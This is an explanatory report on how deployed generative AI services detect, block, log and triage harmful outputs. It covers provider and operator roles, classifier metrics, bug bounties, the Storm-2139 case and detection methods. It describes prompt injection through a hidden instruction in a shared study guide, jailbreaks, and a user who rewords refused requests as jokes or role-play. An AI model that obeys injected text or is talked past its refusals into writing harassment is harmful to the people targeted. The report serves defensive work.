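# Handling abusive and harmful outputs in deployed generative AI services

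## What output handling does in a generative AI service

A generative AI service produces text, images or audio in response to user requests. Some of this material can injure, degrade, deceive or endanger a person, such as encouragement to self-harm or a faked sexual image of a neighbour. Such material is harmful output, regardless of who caused it or what they intended. Content abuse, the deliberate or repeated use of a service to get harmful or forbidden material, is only one source of harmful output.

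Output handling is how a service detects harmful output, blocks or changes it, records it, reviews it and remedies the damage. Two organisations usually share this work. The model provider runs the model and offers access to it, and the operator uses the model to build a product for users. One company can be both, as Microsoft is with its Copilot assistants.

### One request, from the user to the reviewer

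The example service is an invented chat assistant that a small company runs on a large provider's model. A user asks it to write a message that will humiliate a classmate.

The request first reaches the operator's application, meaning the app or website and the software behind it. The operator decides who can use it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to make users register and log in, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card lowers the risk further. The application then adds its own standing instructions (the system prompt), often with earlier messages or retrieved documents, and sends everything to the provider.

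Before the model answers, a classifier usually scores the request. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that scores content for a type of harm. Either organisation can run this input check, and some services have two. Microsoft checks both requests and responses in real time on Foundry, its platform for offering models to other companies. Suppose our user has disguised the request as a joke, and it scores low enough to go through.

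The model now writes its response. Its provider has trained it to decline some requests, and the operator can steer it with the system prompt. A refusal by the model differs from a block by a filter. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier to harmful output that does not directly change how the model behaves. The model may decline to write the cruel message, or it may write it and leave the next step to catch it.

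Next, in the output check, a classifier scores the response itself. Either organisation can run this check too. Under Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models, the operator's application receives an error code instead of the text of a blocked response.

The operator is responsible for display and has to show the user something even when the provider returns nothing. *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), tells operators to decide on this fallback in advance. Many services also stream responses, showing the user each piece as the model writes it, so the opening sentences can arrive before any classifier has checked the end. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its policies, it sometimes holds the stream back, runs extra checks on the whole response and releases it only if it passes.

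Logging and human review come afterwards. Anthropic, which provides the Claude models, advises operators to store an identifier with every call to the model so that they can find specific offending content later. Providers also monitor for abuse themselves, looking for patterns of misuse across many requests. When Microsoft's system detects signs of abuse, it may select a sample of a customer's requests and responses for review. Other AI models do most of the reviewing, and employees step in where necessary. Employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern. User complaints go to the operator, and OpenAI wants a person to monitor that channel.

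There are more places to check when the model is an agent, meaning it can use tools such as a search engine or an email account. Harmful content can appear in what the model sends to a tool and in what the tool returns. Microsoft offers checks at both points, though they are still in preview.

### How responsibility falls between provider and operator

Providers describe the division of responsibility in similar terms and assign much of it to the operator. Google writes that "the onus is on developers" to apply its models responsibly, and that application owners must know their users and how the application might harm them. In *I’m planning to launch a product using the Claude API*, Anthropic calls safety a shared responsibility, admits that its own features are not failsafe and describes its partners as a second line of defence. OpenAI goes further on child safety, and states in *Build with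 child safety in mind* that developers are responsible for ensuring that their users obey the law. Microsoft takes responsibility for the full stack of a finished product like Copilot, including its safety systems, but shares responsibility with customers who build on its platform.

Some division of this work between provider and operator is unavoidable, because a provider cannot know that most of an app's users are fourteen and an operator cannot see how the provider trained the model. But each can reasonably believe that the other is handling a step when neither is.

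Providers differ most clearly in their default settings. Microsoft applies its content filters to the models it sells unless a customer gets approval to switch them off. For Gemini 2.5 and later models, Google leaves its adjustable filters off until the operator turns them on, because it considers the models safe enough for most uses without them. Google always applies only a core set of protections, such as those against content that endangers children. An operator who moved the example service from Microsoft to Google without changing the settings would lose its hate-speech filter.

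When an operator gives an agent on Microsoft's platform its own filter settings, those settings entirely replace the underlying model's, so tool calls go unscanned if the agent's settings leave them out. A smaller problem is that Microsoft's documentation reverses the labels for its severity settings, so an operator who trusted them would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it. "Low" flags everything of low severity and above but is labeled "least restrictive", while "High" flags only the worst content but is labeled "most restrictive".

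The provider can't tell which person wrote the text it sees, and the operator, who knows the user's account, may never read that text. An identifier sent with each request links the text to the account. OpenAI recommends sending one but does not require it, and Anthropic leaves the choice to the operator. Without identifiers, the operator's whole organisation can lose access to the model because of one user's conduct. Even with them, OpenAI currently describes its blocks on individual users as a response to suspicious activity in biology or chemistry, so in practice the operator has to deal with a user who, for example, wants to humiliate a classmate.

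A service can lose human review in the same way. When Microsoft approves a customer for modified abuse monitoring, it does not store the customer's data for that purpose or have people review it, although automated review may continue. Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. An operator might have good privacy reasons for this choice, but if it has no reviewers of its own, nobody reviews the outputs.

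The operator's share of output handling rests largely on advice. Microsoft's *Overview of responsible AI practices for Azure OpenAI models* recommends an incident response plan, a way to roll the system back, a mechanism for blocking people who misuse it (with appeals where appropriate) and channels for user feedback. ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, similarly recommends content filtering, usage monitoring and audit logging for companies that build on others' models. The Center for American Progress, a US think tank, wants providers to require content moderation from the companies that build on their models and to enforce the policies they already have. That diagnosis seems right, because operators can skip a recommendation without anyone noticing, which makes advice a weak basis for their share of the control.

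### The terms for measuring a check

A classifier gives each output a score, and the service acts when the score is at or above a threshold. Someone has to choose that threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful output but also flags more harmless output.

Providers' scores measure different things. Google scores the probability that content is unsafe, whereas Microsoft scores how severe the content is. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", even though many readers would find the second sentence worse. An operator who knows what "medium" means on one platform can therefore infer very little about what it means on the other.

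Four measures describe how a check performs, and each is a share of a different total:

- Prevalence is the share of all outputs that are harmful. It describes the traffic, and the classifier has no part in it.
- The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful outputs that the control flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that the control flags by mistake.
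- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are in fact harmful.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that a check flags, while precision is the share of flagged outputs that are harmful. When harmful output is rare, a check can have a very low false-positive rate and still be wrong about most of what it flags.

The example service sends its users 1,000,000 responses a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Its output classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%, and both rates would change if the operator moved the classifier's threshold. These figures are invented. A real operator would have to estimate all of them except the volume. Prevalence would be hard to estimate because harmful responses that the classifier misses can go unnoticed.

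### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Auditors commonly sort controls by when they act. A preventive control stops a harm before it happens, a detective control reveals that something has gone wrong, and a corrective control limits or repairs the damage. The parts of output handling fall out roughly like this:

| Part | Who usually runs it | Type of control |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and access rules | Operator | Preventive |
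| Input check | Provider, operator or both | Preventive |
| The model's trained refusals | Provider | Preventive |
| Output check before display | Provider, operator or both | Detective in method, preventive in effect |
| Output check during or after display | Provider, operator or both | Detective; corrective if the service withdraws the text |
| Log | Each keeps its own | Detective |
| Abuse monitoring and human review | Provider, operator or both | Detective |
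| User reports | Operator | Detective |
| Removal, account blocks, rollback | Mostly operator; the provider can cut off access | Corrective |

The output check's type depends on whether the user has already read the text, even when the classifier and threshold stay the same. It also depends on configuration. On Microsoft's platform, an operator can set a model's filter to annotate content without blocking it. The platform then returns the label with the response, but the label prevents nothing unless the operator has written code to act on it.

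People do not always agree on how to classify controls. OpenAI arranges its child-safety advice under headings close to these types (prevent, detect, respond) and puts user reporting under prevention. Under the definitions above, reporting is a detective control, because someone has to see the harmful material before they can report it. The difference matters because a service with a report button and no filter could list a preventive control even though nothing stops a harmful response from reaching its first reader.

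### Why harmful content is a security matter

Computer security traditionally protects systems and information. A cruel message about a classmate doesn't leak data or damage a machine, so its connection to security is not obvious.

Handling harmful output is a security task, partly because people attack services to get such output. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes prompt injection as input that alters a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and lists harmful content among its possible results. The defences are filters, alerts, logs and incident plans, which security teams already use for other threats. Microsoft lists filtering harmful outputs among the security considerations for an AI platform. AWS treats guardrails against harmful responses as a security practice and rates the risk of going without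 them as high.

Security methods are useful for handling outputs, but the goal is broader than stopping attacks. Much harmful output involves no attacker, as when someone asks a sincere question about medication and gets a dangerous answer. A team that looked only for attacks would miss these cases.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, uses a similar term for a different problem. Its *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* is about passing a model's output to other software without checking it first. If an application runs a database command that the model has written, a bad command can delete every table. If a web page treats the model's text as code, a hidden script can run in the reader's browser. OWASP recommends treating the model like any untrusted user and encoding its output so that other programs read it as plain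 text.

None of that addresses content that harms people. Encoding turns a malicious script into harmless characters on a screen, but a written threat can still harm its reader after encoding. A hate-speech classifier could pass a polite paragraph that contains a malicious script. A service needs both defences, and evidence that one works does not show that the other does. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) records that OWASP's 2026 list moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth and widened it to cover command-line terminals and programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. These additions still concern harm to computer systems or their data.

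Control SI-15, "Information Output Filtering", in *SP 800-53, Rev. 5* is a closer match. The document is a catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards institute. SI-15 requires an organisation to validate the output of programs it names, so that the information is "consistent with the expected content". NIST had conventional software in mind, and its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker enters a database command in an input field and the program returns data it should not, such as a whole customer table instead of one record. The organisation should detect the extraneous content, prevent its display and alert its monitoring tools.

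Those steps describe an output check quite well, but the word "expected" is hard to apply to a chat assistant, which has no definite correct result in the way that a program looking up one customer record does. The humiliating message is fluent, well formed and exactly what the user asked for. To apply SI-15 to it, the operator has to write down what the service must never show and treat anything on that list as unexpected. This reading is sensible and an auditor could test it, but it is not explicit in NIST's text.

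NIST is adapting the catalogue through a project called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. The project had "AI" in its name until October 2026, when NIST changed it to comply with an executive order on terminology. The planned use cases include assistants built on large language models, but so far NIST has posted an outline only for the overlay that covers predictive AI. An operator who cites SI-15 for a chat assistant's content filter is therefore still relying on its own interpretation.

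## Telling content abuse apart from other harmful output

A reviewer can use a written list of forbidden content to decide whether a response is harmful. The list is less helpful for deciding what to do next, because a service can produce the same words for different reasons.

A classifier that reads only the response gives the same sentence the same score, whatever led the assistant to write it. The example service might tell a lonely student "Nobody in your year would notice if you stopped turning up" after the student asks for help with a diary entry. It might also write that sentence for a student who asked for it to send to a classmate. Or someone might hide an instruction in a shared study guide that makes the assistant say it to anyone who asks for a summary.

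### Three events behind one sentence

The diary case is a malfunction: the user asked in good faith and the service produced something harmful. The student who wants to hurt a classmate is committing content abuse. The study guide is an attack on a user, in which an outsider makes the service harm someone who was only using it. Companies divide the work of triage (the first sorting of reports by kind and urgency) in different ways, but a workable division looks like this:

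| | Malfunction | Content abuse | Attack on a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of judgement | The response | The account | The system, including the documents and tools it reads |
| Evidence needed | The whole conversation, the model version and the settings | The account's other requests, and what the user did after a refusal | The material the model read, and who supplied it |
| Who is harmed | Usually the user | Usually someone else, who may never have used the service | The user, and anyone else who opens the same material |
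| Who triages | Safety or product staff | Abuse staff | Security staff |
| Usual remedy | Help the user; correct the filter, instructions or model | Warn, restrict or close the account; help the victim | Remove the material, close the route, find other victims |

A reviewer can usually recognise a malfunction from one conversation. Identifying abuse takes more evidence, because a single cruel message could come from someone writing a school play about bullying. Twenty requests about the same named child are much harder to explain innocently. In an attack, the account history can badly mislead a reviewer, because the account belongs to the victim and the instruction came from a document someone else wrote.

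Each mistake causes a different problem. An operator who mistakes a malfunction for abuse may suspend a distressed teenager. If the operator mistakes abuse for a malfunction, they will adjust the filter while the user tries another wording. Mistaking an attack for a malfunction leaves the poisoned study guide in place for the next reader.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a companion volume on generative AI, suggests that organisations sort their risks in a similar way, into malfunction, misuse by humans and effects on society as a whole. Information security, which includes prompt injection, falls under misuse. This is too coarse for triage, because it groups the student who wants a cruel message with the person who planted one in the study guide. The operator needs to investigate the student's account in the first case, but help the user who received the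 insult in the second.

### Content abuse and abusive content

"Content abuse" and "abusive content" are easy to confuse. Content abuse is something a person does, while abusive content is a category of material that can appear even when nobody has committed abuse.

NIST's list of twelve risks includes two categories of harmful content. "Dangerous, Violent, or Hateful Content" covers threats, incitement and radicalising material, recommendations to self-harm or break the law, and hateful, disparaging or stereotyping content. "Obscene, Degrading, and/or Abusive Content" covers imagery that can cause harm, including synthetic child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults made without their consent. The sentence about the classmate is degrading in the ordinary sense, but the second category is defined in terms of imagery, so the sentence fits better in the first, as disparaging content.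 An operator who maps its own labels to this list should write down how to classify such cases so that reviewers file the same message in the same category.

NIST also puts "dangerous or violent recommendations" under malfunction and obscene, degrading or abusive content under misuse, while noting that some risks cut across the groups. This is a reasonable first guess about where each kind of material comes from, but it would soon fail as a rule for judging users. People deliberately extract dangerous instructions with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), and an image model could return a sexualised picture to someone who wanted a holiday portrait. NIST does separate false information by intent, calling it misinformation when it is unintentional and disinformation when there is an explicit intent to deceive or harm, though the text itself may be identical in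 both cases.

The confusion also affects counts. If an operator's monthly summary lists "abuse: 400", the number might mean 400 abusive images, possibly all made by one account, or 400 abusive accounts.

### How companies draw the line

Microsoft publishes the classification its security response centre uses to sort reports about AI systems. Security vulnerabilities get a severity rating. Prompt injection is rated "critical" if an attacker can use it to take another user's data, or to perform privileged actions in that user's name, without the user doing anything, and "important" if the user has to click on something first.

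Microsoft does not rate the severity of content issues. It lists eleven categories, from hate speech and self-harm to unfair treatment of demographic groups, and marks each report only as in or out of scope for investigation. Its staff consider how detailed the response is, whether the information is available elsewhere and how the user interacted with the model. They prioritise finished services over experimental ones. The response centre does not accept reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and directs people to the reporting feature in the product or to a separate form. Microsoft gives no reason in the classification, though legal limits on handling such images are a likely one.

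A yes-or-no decision does not record urgency. A slur in a poem and encouragement to commit suicide could both be in scope, and the label would not show which to handle first. Microsoft says the scheme works this way "at this stage", so ratings may follow, but an operator who copies it should add an order of urgency now. The categories also treat intent unevenly. False information counts only if someone created it to deceive or manipulate the public, while encouragement to self-harm counts regardless of intent.

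Google's distinction depends mainly on harm to a victim. Under its October 2023 criteria for AI bug reports, a prompt injection qualified for a reward if the victim could not see it and it changed the victim's account. A jailbreak that produced forbidden content in the researcher's own session did not qualify.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI products until October 2025, defined an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Unlike a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, an abuse risk often comes with the feature itself, so the company keeps the feature and limits how far people can exploit it. For example, if an app lets people look up which of their contacts use it, a spammer could build a large database of users unless the company limits lookups. Google also distinguished methods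 of abuse from single instances. A technique for flooding a Maps listing with undetected fake reviews qualified for the program, but a report that one business probably had fake ratings did not. By the same distinction, one humiliating message from a chat assistant is a case for the abuse team, while a reliable way of getting such messages past the filter is a flaw in the filter.

In October 2025 Google moved AI issues into a separate reward programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) announced a single set of rules and reward tables for security and abuse, and directed content-based safety concerns to each product's feedback feature. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward goes to attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Search or Gemini. Infosecurity Magazine's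 *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that multipliers can raise the payment for a single issue to $30,000. Both outlets list prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope. A prompt injection that changes a victim's account or data presumably still qualifies, since such attacks remain in scope.

Google has given several reasons for keeping content issues out of its reward programme. According to SecurityWeek, it told researchers that the programme exists to get security and abuse reports to the company directly and reward them promptly, and that a reward programme is the wrong format for content. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that in-product feedback captures the user's context and the model version, which safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. Google's earlier review, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*,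 explained that reviewers struggle to reproduce reports because a language model's outputs vary with context, and that a valid bug is harder to define because people control these systems in ordinary language.

### Whether outside researchers have a proper channel

These reasons are fairly convincing for one bad response, but weaker for a researcher who has found a method that works across fifty different prompts. A feedback button attached to a single response is a poor place to explain a pattern, and the reward programme pays nothing for it. The need for metadata isn't a decisive reason either, because a reporting form could ask for the model version and the full conversation.

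Other laboratories now pay for some safety reports. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacker text that hijacks another person's agent at least half the time, as well as ways to evade account bans. The safety and security teams triage the reports and can pass them to each other, which is sensible because reports will often reach the wrong team. Jailbreaks are also out of scope. OpenAI may still reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy.

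AI companies pay for jailbreaks mostly in biology. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards to $50,000. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works across many prompts. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws out detailed information about biological threats. Both programmes require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic does not let participants publish a jailbreak without its consent, even after fixing it.

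The objection is partly out of date, but it still holds for most everyday harm. Someone who found a dependable way to make a chat assistant write bullying messages would have no obvious claim to a reward from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, though Microsoft welcomes safety submissions through its response centre. Security research pays much better. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that exceptional critical findings can now earn that sum.

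A paid reporting channel that is open to everyone can attract more invalid reports than reviewers can handle. Google stopped accepting product vulnerability reports in its open-source bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Bad model outputs are easier to produce than software bugs, so a general bounty for them would probably attract even more invalid reports. A small operator can avoid much of this by offering an unpaid form with fields for the method, several examples and the dates, and by having a person read the submissions.

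### Storm-2139: stolen access and forbidden images

A single operation can combine an attack on customers with content abuse. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes a network that the company calls Storm-2139. Its members used credentials they found exposed in public sources to get into customers' accounts with AI services. They altered what the services could do and resold access, along with instructions for making forbidden material, including nonconsensual intimate images of celebrities.

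Microsoft divides the network into creators who built the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, often at several price levels, and users who made the images. In December 2024 it sued ten unidentified people in federal court in Virginia, and the court allowed it to seize a website the operation depended on. After the filings became public in January, members of the network speculated about who the defendants were and blamed one another. Some posted personal information about Microsoft's lawyers. In February 2025 Microsoft named four developers, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing to refer people to law enforcement.

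Microsoft treats the members' reaction as a sign that legal action disrupts and deters such groups. The seizure plainly took a website away from them, but it is harder to establish from their chatter that they were deterred. Microsoft, which is also the plaintiff, gives no figures on how many images the network made or whether the abuse declined afterwards.

The case shows why triage shouldn't stop at the account. A reviewer who looked at one response would see a forbidden image and perhaps a filter that needed work. A reviewer who looked at the whole account would see a paying customer producing sexual images of celebrities, and might close it. That would cut off access through that account, but it would also punish a business whose credentials someone else had taken. To find both the intruders and the people buying from them, the reviewer would have to compare accounts and ask who held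 the credentials. The celebrities might never have used the service, so a complaints process that required an account would have shut them out.

### Abuse that passes every content filter

The Storm-2139 images were recognisable as forbidden, but some abuse involves no output that a content filter would catch. Potapov's *Your generative AI product is evolving fast* gives the example of sextortion, in which someone threatens to release sexual images of a victim unless the victim complies. A text generator can help write persuasive, personalised messages for this purpose without producing anything explicit, and the harm happens on another platform.

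A filter fails on polite extortion because the facts that make the message harmful are not in its text. "I would hate for this to become awkward for your family, so please reply tonight" could come from a landlord, a novelist or an extortionist. Whether it is extortion depends on who receives it and what the sender could use against them. Lowering the filter's threshold would flag many ordinary firm letters and still miss the polite threats.

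Abusers can also spread the work over several services. Potapov describes a chain in which one tool writes the script, another clones a trusted person's voice and a third makes false evidence. Each company sees only one step, which may look innocent. Potapov works for the Tech Coalition, an industry alliance against online child sexual exploitation, and the article is partly an invitation to join. The mechanism is sound, but its share of all abuse is unknown, and the article gives no estimate.

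Such scripts also make a filter seem more effective than it is. The example service produces 1,000 harmful responses a day, and its classifier catches 950. Suppose reviewers arrived at those figures by reading each response in isolation, and they marked as harmless another 100 convincing extortion scripts that the service writes each day. If the classifier flags none of those scripts, it catches 950 of 1,100 harmful responses, or about 86%, while the operator still believes it catches 95%.

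Services have to rely on other evidence, such as a victim's complaint, a warning from another company or a pattern across the account's requests. Potapov recommends classifiers that look for coercion and escalation over a whole exchange, because each message may be acceptable on its own. This is account-level detection, which has its own limits and privacy drawbacks.

### Judging conduct when intent is invisible

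An operator's reviewers cannot see what a user intends. A request for a threatening message might come from a bully, a screenwriter or a teacher preparing a lesson, and all three can give the same explanation. If identifying content abuse required knowing the user's intent, reviewers would have to guess, and they would probably guess worse about people whose language or humour they did not share.

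The objection holds for single requests but is much weaker against a judgement based on conduct, which leaves records. A user who asks for a cruel message, is refused and then asks for help with something else has given the operator little evidence of intent. The evidence is much stronger if the user rewords the request nine times, keeps the same child's full name in each version and drops the story about a school play once the model complies. Using stolen credentials or opening a new account after a ban is also evidence. None of this proves intent beyond doubt, and a penetration tester or a persistent novelist can produce a similar record.

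The operator can reduce the damage from wrong guesses by requiring more evidence for more severe remedies. It can block a harmful response without judging the user, because the text is harmful whoever asked for it. To issue a warning, it needs some sign that the user wanted the harmful result. Closing an account should require a pattern of abuse, review by a person, and a chance for the user to explain. In cases as serious as a credible threat to someone's life, the operator may have to act before it sees a pattern, and should then choose a reversible step, such as a temporary suspension.

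Reviewers also need the option to record "cause unknown". If their form lists only malfunction, abuse and attack, they will pick one even when they are unsure, and the operator's statistics will overstate how certain they were.

### Three reports in one morning

The example service receives three reports, each containing the sentence "Nobody in your year would notice if you stopped turning up."

The first report is from the student with the diary. The reviewer opens the conversation and finds three messages about feeling left out, no request for criticism, and no outside document. The output classifier scored the response just under the threshold. The response is a malfunction. The report is also the most urgent of the morning because the student may be at risk, so the reviewer first makes sure the student sees a message with sources of help. The reviewer then runs the same conversation twenty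 times and gets a similar insult twice, so a single attempt could easily have missed it. The operator sends the provider the conversation, the model version and the test result, and takes no action on the student's account.

A school sends the second report, a screenshot from a pupil's phone. The school has no account with the service, so the form has to accept reports from outsiders. The abuse team searches the stored responses and finds one account that made fourteen requests about the same named pupil over two days. The model refused nine of them, and each time the user tried again, presenting the request as a joke, a story or a role-play. The team treats this as content abuse, restricts the account, keeps the records and tells the user how to appeal. It cannot delete the message from the pupil's phone, but it can give the school a contact and check whether the same account has targeted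 anyone else.

The third report comes from a user who asked for a summary of a study guide. The complaint is much like the diary complaint, and the user's history is just as ordinary. But the log includes the document the assistant retrieved, and the reviewer finds a hidden line in it with an instruction to insult the reader. The security team takes over, removes the guide, and contacts the 37 other users who have opened it. The team also examines the account that uploaded the guide, keeping in mind that this account may have been stolen too.

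Under Microsoft's ratings this prompt injection would be neither critical nor important, because the attacker took no data and performed no privileged action. Google's programme would probably pay nothing for it either, although SecurityWeek lists persistent manipulation of a victim's AI environment as in scope, so an instruction that was saved in the assistant's memory might qualify. The operator has reason to be stricter with its own service, because an attacker could later use the same route to steal data. If its log had kept the response but not the study guide, the reviewer could not have told this report from the diary report, and would probably have spent time adjusting the threshold.

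## Detecting harmful content in a single response

A reviewer investigating a complaint can read the whole conversation, search the account and rerun the prompt twenty times. The example service's output check, by contrast, has to judge a million responses a day, each in a fraction of a second and often from little more than the text. Before software can do that, someone has to turn the operator's policy into labels.

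### Turning a written policy into labels

Two people applying a policy that says only "no bullying" will soon disagree about what violates it. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how to write a policy for a model that classifies text against it. It recommends including an instruction, definitions of the key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and four to six short borderline examples, some that violate the policy and some that don't. It also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally", state which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. All of this advice would help human reviewers too.

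The borderline examples are probably the most useful. For the example service, "Nobody in your year would notice if you stopped turning up" violates the policy as a message to a classmate, but not as a bully's line in a school play. "Your presentation was dull and too long" does not violate it either. The guide's sample policy on spam gives each item two labels, one for what the text contains and one for what it asks for. That distinction is useful for abuse too, because a request for an insult need not contain one.

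Microsoft sorts harmful content into hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. Bullying appears in the descriptions of three of the four categories, so adjusting only the hate filter does not cover all of it. The severity levels are also hard to tell apart. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid" as an example of low-severity hate, but places insults and bullying at medium. The sentence about the classmate could be low or medium hate, or medium self-harm if "stopped turning up" is read as a suggestion of self-harm.

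A severity level also doesn't determine what the service should do. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a bereaved person who describes thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. An operator who applied the strictest setting to users' messages would block that person's request for help.

### Severity and probability

Google Cloud gives each response two scores in every category, one for how likely the content is to be harmful and one for how severe the harm would be. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and translate into four levels, from negligible to high. By default, the filter blocks a response if either score reaches the operator's chosen level.

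In one of Google Cloud's sample results, a response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content, which counts as high, and 0.43 for severity, which counts as medium. A Google filter set to block only "high" would stop it because of the probability score. Microsoft's filter grades only severity, so if it also rated the response medium, its "High" setting would let the response through. At these settings, Google's filter would probably also block an unmistakable but mild insult that Microsoft's would allow.

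The difference can also arise within Google Cloud, because the web console lets an operator block by probability only, while the programming interface can also use severity. A response with low probability and high severity would then pass in the console at a setting that blocks it through the interface. The filter also has no version number of its own, and Google may change it when it releases a new model, so an operator who upgrades the model should test the filter again.

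### Word lists and hash matching

A word list is the simplest detector. The operator lists forbidden words or phrases, and the software searches each response for them, ignoring capitalisation and punctuation, and reports any match. This takes almost no computation, and an auditor can see exactly why the software flagged a response. It works for fixed strings, such as a particular slur or the name of a child protected by a court order.

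Keyword lists fail when harm depends on meaning. No plausible list would include any of the words in the sentence about the classmate, and a list that includes "bomb" would flag "You are the bomb!", which Microsoft grades as safe. OpenAI's guide also warns that keyword rules handle satire and coded language poorly.

Hash matching detects copies of known illegal images. A hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With an ordinary hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so services use perceptual hashes, which change little when the image changes little. The software shrinks the image, records its pattern of light and dark as a string of bits and compares that string with the codes of known illegal images. If few enough bits differ, it reports a match. The service can do this without storing the illegal images.

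Hash matching takes little compute and is rarely wrong, but it recognises only images that someone has already found and listed. A generative model makes new images, so its outputs are unlikely to match any on the list. Hash matching is more useful for checking pictures that users upload for editing, and for stopping images that the service has already removed from coming back.

### Trained classifiers

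A trained classifier can recognise harmful content that nobody has listed. People first label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe, and training adjusts the classifier until its scores match the labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that the classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from the examples. The classifier runs quickly and takes little compute, but the operator has to retrain it whenever the policy changes, and it is likely to miss kinds of harm that were rare in its training data.

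Qwen3Guard, a family of open classifiers from the Chinese company Alibaba, illustrates the importance of that data. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes more than 1.19 million training samples from people and models. The team paired unsafe prompts with safe ones that had the same structure, such as questions about making a bomb and making a cake, so that the classifier would not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm.

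Qwen3Guard adds a third label, "controversial", to "safe" and "unsafe". To find controversial samples, the team trained a stricter and a more lenient model on one half of the data and had both label the other half. The team labeled a sample controversial when the two models disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

The choice between strict and loose mode greatly affects the results. The team reports F1 scores, which combine precision and detection rate and are high only when both are high. On one public set of prompts, the largest version scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. On another set, whose labels follow a more permissive policy, it scores 68.8 and 81.3. The classifier is the same in each case, so much of its apparent accuracy is agreement with the policy behind the labels. The headline averages use the better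 mode for each test set, so they overstate the performance available to an operator, who has to choose a mode before seeing the correct labels.

When judging English responses, the largest version of Qwen3Guard averages 83.9 on that basis and the smallest 82.0, although the smallest has less than a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A small operator could reasonably start with the smallest version, but would still need its own label for bullying, because Qwen3Guard groups harassment with defamation and some misinformation under a broad "unethical acts" category.

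### Language models that read the policy

A language model can also judge whether a response breaks the operator's policy. The operator sends it the written policy and the response, and the model reasons about how the rules apply and returns a label, often with an explanation. The operator can change the policy by editing the text. This method suits new harms and small operators, for which thousands of labelled examples aren't available.

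OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model for detecting harmful content that comes in two sizes. For its *Technical Report* (2025), OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger version scored 46.3%, the smaller 43.6% and OpenAI's internal equivalent, Safety Reasoner, 52.2%. Accuracy on individual policies is higher than these figures. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, for example, 86% accuracy on each would produce about 47% overall. Still, the guide advises operators to experiment with how many policies they combine, because each extra one lowers accuracy a little.

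Judges are slow and use a lot of computing power. In some of its recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of total computing power to safety reasoning. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still detect harmful content better than gpt-oss-safeguard. It warns that the model's reasoning can contain invented content, including rules that are not in the policy. An auditor can use this reasoning to find a decision worth checking, but shouldn't treat it as proof of how the model reached that decision.

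### Probes that read the model's activations

A language model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input instead of the finished text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1.

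A linear probe adds very little computation because it uses activations the model already computes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion. In earlier work, Anthropic found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model.

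Turning many token scores into one decision is difficult. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested ways to do this on requests for help with cyberattacks. A linear probe that averaged its scores missed 99% of the harmful requests in very long inputs, because thousands of ordinary tokens diluted the few that mattered. One probe that took the highest score instead missed none of those requests but flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. The team selected a design that averages scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, which missed 3% of the harmful requests and flagged 1.2% of the harmless inputs.

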